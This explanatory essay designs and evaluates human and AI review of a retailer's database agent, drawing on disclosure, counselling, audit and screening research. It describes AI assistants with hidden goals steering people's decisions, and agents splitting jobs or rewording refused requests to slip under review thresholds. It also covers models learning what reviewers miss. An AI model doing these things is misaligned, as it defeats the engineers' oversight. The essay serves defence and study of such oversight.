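Another kind of warning is disclosure that an adviser profits from a particular answer. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can make the advice worse. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, the researchers divided 146 students into advisers and estimators and had them guess how much money was in six jars. Advisers could handle each jar for as long as they liked, while estimators saw it for ten seconds and received an adviser's suggestion on paper.

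Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more. Estimators who were told discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, so they earned less than estimators who weren't told. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the listener, or they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments in which disclosure backfired, including one with house prices.

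Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers gained only if the person chose the other. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of people followed the advice if the conflict of interest was secret and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they felt more uncomfortable turning it down, partly because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that this pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source.

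In some later experiments, though, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when the adviser's profession was expected to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew the narrow range that contained the right answer, and many recommended a number outside it. A doctor who prefers a sponsor's drug, by contrast, can usually defend the choice and may sincerely believe in it.

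That is a reasonable objection, though Cain is defending his own work. In a repeat of the house-price experiment, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but there was little or no effect on the people they advised. The harm to those people is therefore less certain than the change in advisers' behaviour.

### What a useful warning would look like

An engineer doesn't have to worry about insulting an agent, so the pressure to go along with a disclosed interest is probably weaker in AI review. But with only a general warning, the engineer still doesn't know how far to discount what the agent writes. People find it hard to discount information even in simple cases. Cain and Banker cite research in which numbers influenced people's estimates even though they knew the numbers were random. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, open labelling and a warning hardly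 reduced the chatbot's influence.

Warnings may also lead a model to exaggerate more without intending to. If warned raters discount a model's claims and developers train it on those raters' approvals, the training could favour stronger claims. None of these experiments tested this, but the effect would be much the same as if an adviser exaggerated on purpose.

The warning should come from the retailer's software rather than the agent, because people may take an agent's admission of bias as a sign of honesty. It should also be specific and appear only when it applies. For example, "The last backup is from Sunday. Make a new one before you approve this" gives the engineer a fact and something to do about it, unlike a general warning such as "Check AI output carefully."

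### A second opinion for borrowers in Chicago

An independent adviser can do more than a notice, because the adviser looks at the particular offer. Robertson (2011) concluded that having an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else for how well laypeople decided. People were poor judges of whether they needed one, which is a reason to provide one automatically.

Illinois tried this with mortgages in September 2006. In ten Chicago ZIP codes, people with low credit scores had to take any offer from a state-licensed lender to a counsellor. People with higher scores had to see one only if they chose certain risky loans, such as some with penalties for early repayment. The counsellor checked the borrower's income, explained the offer and pointed out problems, but the borrower could still accept it. The lender had to pay the $300 fee.

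The counsellors told about half of some 1,200 borrowers that they couldn't afford the loan or could barely afford it, and saw signs of fraud in 9% of cases. Most people with adjustable-rate loans didn't know that their payments could change.

*Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013) compared these districts with similar parts of Chicago. Applications to state-licensed lenders fell by 51%, against 14% in the other districts, and the number of loans these lenders made fell by 61%. Only 46 of the 89 active lenders stayed.

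The rule had no clear effect on defaults overall. Among borrowers with low credit scores who used state-licensed lenders, the share who defaulted within 18 months was 6 to 7 percentage points lower than the roughly 27% expected without the rule. This result was statistically significant with only one of the two comparison groups, and it disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues looked only at lenders that had stayed. The improvement therefore seems to have come from lenders leaving rather than from what the counsellors told borrowers.

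Lenders had several reasons to leave. Counsellors entered their findings in a state database, and lenders feared that the authorities or borrowers' lawyers might use it against them. They could also lose the right to repossess a home because of a clerical error. The rule covered only ten districts, so lenders could easily do business elsewhere. Some may also have left to discredit the rule. Community groups also opposed it, accusing the state of discriminating against the mostly Black and Hispanic residents, and the state suspended it after 20 weeks.

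### How borrowers avoided the counsellor

A rule requiring some mortgage borrowers to see a counsellor reduced risky borrowing only among people who never saw one. *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014) reports that borrowers who had to see a counsellor chose much the same kinds of loan as similar people elsewhere, while those who could avoid the session by picking a less risky loan often did so. The published version, *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2020), reports that the second group became 10% to 40% less likely to choose a high-risk loan.

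Records of 191 sessions help explain why the advice had so little effect. About 19% of borrowers dropped their offer, and the share was higher when the counsellor had called the offer unaffordable or fraudulent. But about half of the problem loans that went ahead were unchanged. Many sessions took place only days before closing, when refusing meant a long delay for people who might need the money urgently. An offer from another lender would also have required another session.

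The advice itself may have been good. In a sample of 121 loans, those that counsellors had flagged but borrowers took anyway were 6.5 percentage points more likely to default than the rest, although the sample is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

The retailer should therefore bring in its adviser while the engineer can still choose something else. If the adviser looks at the agent's plan on Monday, there is time to make a backup, but a warning about the merge half an hour before the catalogue goes out comes too late to help much.

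The trigger for the second opinion also matters. In Chicago, the easiest way to avoid it was to choose a safer loan. The retailer can copy this by requiring a second opinion for requests that cover all records, have no end date or lack a recent backup. The agent, or the person who sets up its jobs, can then avoid the delay by asking for less. But the software has to count everything in a job together, because the agent could otherwise split 4,100 merges into 41 batches of 100, each too small to trigger a second opinion.

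### A second model as the adviser

A second AI model can look at sixty requests a day for every engineer, which a human adviser can't. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a model in this role with 120 people recruited online. Each person made four decisions after a chat with an AI assistant, choosing a job candidate, an investment fund, a strategy to present to a company's board, and which files a coding assistant could open.

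In two of the four chats, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or open up far more files than the job required. In the other two, it helped honestly. Some participants also had an adviser, a second model that read the conversation as it happened. The adviser either stayed silent or sent the participant a note of two or three sentences suggesting what to do. The assistant couldn't see these notes, and the adviser couldn't block anything.

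When the assistant had a hidden goal, it got the decision that served that goal in 65.4% of chats without the adviser and 30.4% with the adviser. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board strategy. For hiring it fell by only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The adviser also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people with an adviser made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the adviser tended to mistake an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it made some people too worried about the worst case.

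False alarms did less damage in the file-access task, which is the closest to the retailer's problem. People who hesitated to give an honest assistant access to a whole folder usually offered specific files instead, or pasted in the text it needed. An engineer who offers access to the 4,100 pairs instead of the whole database has made a similar and probably good change.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models took the place of the people. The steering succeeded in 34.7% of these without an adviser and 12.3% with one, but honest assistants also succeeded 14.8 percentage points less often when there was an adviser. An adviser no more capable than the model it protected still cut successful steering to 13.5%, and one as capable as the steering model cut it to 10.8%. If this holds for people, a retailer could use a small, cheap model as the adviser.

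In the simulations, steering succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the adviser's notes explained the problem than when the adviser could send only a general risk alert. This fits the evidence on consumer warnings, but the simulated deciders followed the adviser much more closely than people did, so the result needs testing with people.

### How common steering must be for an adviser to pay

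An adviser prevents some wrongful approvals and causes some wrongful refusals, so its value depends on how often requests involve steering. In the experiment with people, it prevented 35 bad decisions in every 100 steered cases and caused 8.6 in every 100 honest ones. If *p* is the share of cases that involve steering and both mistakes cost the same, the adviser breaks even when

35 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

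which gives *p* = 8.6 ÷ 43.6, or about 20%. If a wrongful approval costs ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, the 35 becomes 350 and the break-even share falls to about 2.4%. The table also shows the less favourable result from the simulations, where the adviser prevented 22.3 bad decisions per 100 steered cases and caused 14.8 per 100 honest ones.

| Cost of a wrongful approval compared with a wrongful refusal | Break-even share, experiment with people | Break-even share, simulations |
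|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 25 times ($500 and $20) | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 times ($20,000 and $20) | 0.02% | 0.07% |

An adviser would be worthwhile for minor requests only if steering were fairly common, but one steered request in several thousand might be enough to justify an adviser for requests for write access to the whole database. The retailer doesn't know what share of its requests are steered, but it doesn't need a precise figure for the most serious ones.

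The calculation assumes the adviser is free. Suppose instead that each note takes a dollar's worth of the engineer's time, a wrongful approval costs $20,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $20. If one request in 1,000 involves steering, the adviser saves about $7 per request in wrongful approvals and adds about $1.70 in wrongful refusals, so it is still worth the engineer's time. At one in 4,000, the savings and the wrongful refusals almost cancel out, so the adviser loses about a dollar per request.

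It also assumes that the adviser works equally well however rare steering is. Half of the chats in the experiment involved steering, so a participant who believed every warning would often have been right. If only 2% of requests involved steering, and the adviser warned about 90% of those and 20% of the honest ones, it would give 18 correct warnings and 196 false ones per 1,000 requests. An engineer who finds that 11 out of 12 warnings are wrong will probably stop reading them.

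The 8.6-point figure is uncertain because it comes from a small experiment designed mainly to measure the benefit. If the true loss were twice as large, the break-even share for equally serious mistakes would be 33% instead of 20%. But the calculation may also overstate the loss, because it counts every departure from the right answer as a full mistake, and some people with an honest assistant had only chosen a narrower option.

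### Where an AI adviser could fail

The participants were mostly young adults in an online study who knew little about the candidates or funds beyond what the researchers had given them. Engineers know their own systems, so they may need the adviser less and reject more of its false alarms. They also review many more requests than the participants did. Each participant had only four chats of 9 to 11 turns, so the experiment can't show whether people still read the notes after a month.

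The adviser and the assistant were from the same family of Google models. The adviser still helped, but related models may miss the same errors. If both treat two customers called Maria Santos as the same person, the adviser's silence will only make the engineer more confident. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes.

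The agent could also persuade the adviser. The simulated deciders were AI models too, and without an adviser, the steering worked on them in about a third of cases. An adviser only watches the conversation, which may make it harder to sway. But the general instructions for the steering model didn't mention an adviser, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent has learned to get its requests past one. The retailer could have the adviser assess the form and the records before reading the agent's reasons, just as the engineer gives a first view of serious requests.

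A conversation alone won't reveal an honest mistake, such as a faulty matching rule that the agent describes accurately. The retailer should therefore give its adviser read access to the customer records and ask it to look for wrong matches as well as one-sided arguments. The retailer shouldn't judge the adviser by how many requests go through, or the adviser will no longer be independent.

**The adviser's note should appear beside the agent's request.** Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount biased advice only when they knew which of the two advisers was biased, the bias was obvious, and both opinions arrived together. The retailer can label the two texts and show them side by side, but it can't make a subtle bias obvious. The note should therefore name one thing to check, such as "Pairs 12 and 40 have different birthdays", and link to the records.

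When the adviser has nothing to report, the screen shouldn't show a green tick or a "safe" label. People in the experiment rated their trust in the adviser at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and an engineer who trusts it that much may approve anything it doesn't flag. For the same reason, the adviser shouldn't replace the colleague who confirms irreversible actions.

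## Checking that the protections are followed and that they work

A protection can fail without anyone noticing, either because people stop following it or because the persuader adapts to it. In both cases, the rule is still in the handbook and the approval screen looks the same.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, found employers who believed they had human review when they often didn't. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought software only helped their hiring managers choose between job applicants. But managers with many applications often seemed to skip the low-scoring ones. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every score but only glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them. A person still clicked the button each time, so a log of clicks would have looked fully compliant.

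Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) found in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* that when Indian life insurance agents had to disclose their commission on one product, they began recommending others that also paid high commissions but didn't require disclosure. An inspector who checked only whether agents made the required disclosures could have found nothing wrong.

### Signs in the approval log

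The retailer's software logs when each request arrives, who answers it and how long they take. Four patterns in that log are worth investigating.

| What the log shows | Possible harmless reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers confirm serious requests within seconds | They looked at the records before opening the form | Whether anyone opened the records that day |
| Managers waive most overnight waits as urgent | It was a bad week | Whether anything on the list of emergencies happened |
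| Many requests fall just below the size that triggers a second opinion | Many jobs are that size | Request sizes before the limit existed, and the total for each job |
| Refused requests return in new words | Something has changed since the refusal | Whether the action, the records or the access differ, ignoring the text |

Fast confirmations and routine waivers suggest that people have stopped following the rules. Split and reworded requests suggest that the agent has found a way around the rules, although people can do this too. For example, an engineer who is tired of waiting may tell the agent to merge records in batches of 99 to stay under a limit.

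Mitchell and colleagues suggest subtler signs. Review times may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or stay flat while requests get more complicated. Reviewers may stop asking questions even when more is at stake. The retailer could also check whether the agent's text becomes more confident or easier to skim as engineers tire.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people start to work towards whatever their employer measures. If the retailer flags every confirmation that takes less than 30 seconds, some engineers will simply leave the form open until the 30 seconds have passed.

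The log also can't show whether the decisions were right. A fall in refusals could mean that the engineers are tired or that the agent has improved. To find out, the retailer needs cases with known answers and something to compare the results with.

### How a financial regulator tests its own rules

The FCA's evaluation of its pause on gap insurance is a good model. Brauner and colleagues worked through ten questions, most with an expected answer based on forecasts the FCA had made before the rule began. The retailer could write down that a second confirmation should cut wrongful approvals from 40% to 30% and delay good requests by no more than two hours on average. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, also calls for a written test plan with the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*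 points out that without such a plan, an organisation can justify almost any kind of oversight afterwards as the best available.

The forecast should rest on more than what people say they will do. The FCA's consumer survey overstated how many people would switch to separate insurers. The FCA had thought these insurers could reach 40% of sales, but they reached 8%.

Before measuring the rule's effect, Brauner and colleagues checked whether dealers were following it, using sales dates, a customer survey and what the FCA's supervisors knew about the firms. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether a rule that seems to have no effect is a bad rule or just wasn't followed. Australia's cooling-off period is hard to judge because many salespeople never mentioned it. Before the retailer concludes that a second confirmation is useless, it should likewise find out whether the second engineer actually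 reads the form.

The next step is to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Comparing the weeks before and after can mislead, because the agent's developer may have released a better model in the meantime. The FCA had to use sales of another insurance product as its comparison. The retailer can do better by sending a random half of its requests through the new process and the rest through the old one. For a rule that affects an engineer's whole day, such as a cap on the number of requests, the retailer would have to randomize whole days or weeks instead, which takes longer.

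The last step is to publish the result even when it is disappointing. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined an FCA rule that stops insurers from charging loyal customers more than new ones. The FCA had forecast that motor insurance customers would save £2.5 billion over ten years. The new estimate was about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, and acknowledged that their method might have missed a small one.

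The retailer doesn't have to tell the public, but its engineers and managers should see the forecast and the result side by side. Otherwise they may relax other checks because they think this one works better than it does.

### Mystery shoppers and planted requests

In mystery shopping, a tester poses as a customer to see how a seller behaves. Anagol and colleagues used this method on the insurance agents. According to IFMR LEAD, a research organisation in India, nine shoppers completed 823 meetings in two cities. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions. Surveys of real customers would have missed much of this, because people often don't know they got bad advice.

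In AI review, the tester plays the seller to test the reviewer. The retailer plants requests with known answers among the real ones and counts how many the engineers get right. Anthropic did this when it showed people testing its coding agent a dangerous command in place of the real one. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting errors regularly, as long as they don't harm anyone or make the reviewers' work worse. It also advises recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

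A planted request must have no effect if an engineer approves it. The software should block the action, record the answer and then tell the engineer that the request was a test. Engineers should know that the retailer plants requests, but not which ones.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used planted tests. Many use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Typically, 1% to 4% of bags get one. The security officer, called a screener, presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

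The main evidence that this measures something useful is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher on planted images went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

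Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than of the planted images, which were easier to spot. An engineer who catches 90% of planted requests will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the real ones. The study also doesn't show whether planting images makes screeners better at their job.

The test became less informative over the four years. Scores rose, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it took more images to tell them apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%, which would also be a sensible rule for planted requests.

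Some planted images look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports an experiment with 83 screeners in which odd angles made threats easier to spot. Only about one image in six had this flaw, and without it screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. A few unrealistic tests therefore don't ruin the method. The retailer can avoid most of them by copying a real request from the same job and changing one fact, such as making the backup a month old.

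Covert tests are still necessary, because planted images test only how well people read X-rays, while a bag carried through by a tester also tests the hand search. The retailer could similarly have a colleague set up a job that tries to get too much access. The job would run on a copy of the database and go through the whole approval process. This test could reveal that the agent can still reach engineers through the team's chat, which a request planted on the approval screen would not show.

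### Why tests should resemble an ordinary day

People miss more when there is rarely anything to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* with 14 breast cancer radiologists at an American hospital, who had agreed to take part. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists’ normal work. They gave the X-rays invented names and kept them out of the official records. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted X-ray.

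About 1% of the X-rays the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 X-rays, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12%. The session differed from normal work in other ways, but the radiologists knew it was an experiment, so they had less reason to be careful.

A test session full of bad requests will therefore probably make engineers look better at catching them than they are. The retailer can still use such a session to compare two versions of the agent's text, but not to estimate the share of bad requests that engineers catch in ordinary work. Planted requests should be few enough that the day still feels normal to the engineers.

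### How many cases a test needs

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the retailer's engineers now review 1,000 requests a week, 50 of which should be refused. They approve 40% of those 50, or 20 a week. The retailer hopes a new rule will cut that rate to 30%, and applies it to a random half of the requests.

A small test could miss a real improvement or mistake luck for one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). The number of bad requests needed in each group is then

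(1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the power, and 0.35 is the average of the two approval rates. Two groups of 356 require 712 bad requests, which takes about 14 weeks at 50 a week. If the retailer plants another 50 a week, it takes about seven weeks.

| Wrongful approvals fall from 40% to | Bad requests needed in each group | Weeks with real requests only | Weeks with 50 planted requests added |
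|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 356 | 14 | 7 |
| 35% | 1,471 | 59 | 29 |

Detecting a five-point improvement takes a test about four times as long as detecting a ten-point one. A retailer that expects only a small effect may be better off testing a stronger rule.

Another advantage of planted requests is that the retailer already knows the right answers. To find the 20 wrongful approvals among the real requests, somebody would have to recheck about 950 approvals every week. If that is too much work, the retailer can rely on the 50 planted requests alone and wait 14 weeks. But planting 50 doubles the number of bad requests the engineers see, which may make them more alert than usual. This should affect both groups about equally, so the comparison is still fair, but both approval rates will look better than they normally are.

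These numbers are enough to judge a rule but not a person. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed to see about 100 planted images to get a roughly reliable score, and about 200 before the score should have consequences. If ten engineers share 50 planted requests a week, each needs 20 weeks to reach 100.

### Counting wrongful refusals and hours of delay

Wrongful approvals will fall even if a rule only makes engineers refuse more of everything. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that, in experiments on rare targets, people's readiness to say "yes, there's a threat" changes how many threats they find and how many false alarms they raise. The retailer should therefore plant good requests as well as bad ones, as Evans and colleagues did with healthy X-rays. It should also record how long jobs wait for an answer.

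Suppose that the new rule had these effects across all 1,000 requests, again with invented figures:

| Each week | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests approved, out of 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Good requests refused, out of 950 | 19 | 38 |
| Hours that jobs spend waiting | 40 | 140 |

If a wrongful approval costs $500, the rule saves $2,500 a week. The 19 extra wrongful refusals cost $380 at $20 each, and the 100 extra hours of waiting cost $1,500 at $15 an hour, so the retailer gains $620. If an hour of waiting costs $25, the retailer loses $380. For requests where one wrongful approval costs $20,000, the cost of the delay is small by comparison.

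Wrongful refusals are easier to measure than wrongful approvals. Somebody only has to recheck the requests that engineers refused, and because there are so many good requests, a rise in the wrongful refusal rate from 2% to 4% would show up within about two and a half weeks.

If engineers have to refuse one request in twenty, the problem may be the agent. The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. In that case, narrowing the agent's job might help more than any improvement to the review.

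### Keeping the results away from the agent's training

The test produces a list of bad requests that engineers approved. The retailer can use the list to find where its review is weak, but it would also be ideal for training a model to get bad requests through. Training that rewards approval already gives a model an incentive to mislead, and training on these results would teach it more precisely what reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model able to predict what a reviewer won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem.

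This can happen without any training. An employee might rewrite the agent's instructions to imitate requests that won quick approval, or the agent might read its old requests in a shared log and copy the successful ones. The retailer should keep the test results where the agent can't read them, and check whether the model's supplier may train on the retailer's approval records.

The retailer can still use what it learns to correct the agent, as long as it scores each request by whether it deserved approval rather than by whether an engineer approved it. Otherwise, a bad request that an engineer approved would count as a success.

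### Who should run the test

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who appoints the tester. The factories were required to have their pollution audited, but they chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

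The experiment covered 473 factories, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of the reports, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

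The person in charge of the test at the retailer should be someone whose own results don't depend on how fast jobs finish, such as an internal auditor or the head of security. The manager who wants the database clean by six and the company that supplies the agent are both poor choices. The person in charge should choose the planted requests, keep the answers, and report to someone who can change the rules. A second person should re-mark a few randomly chosen cases, as the agencies did in Gujarat. In a small company, two teams could test each other's reviews.

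Mitchell and colleagues recommend against giving reviewers productivity targets that discourage careful checking, because an engineer who has to clear 100 requests a day will skip the checks whatever the test finds.

When an engineer approves a planted bad request, the owner should first ask what made the problem easy to miss. The form may have shown the backup's age at the bottom, or the request may have been the fortieth that afternoon. If engineers expect blame, they will put their effort into guessing which requests are planted.
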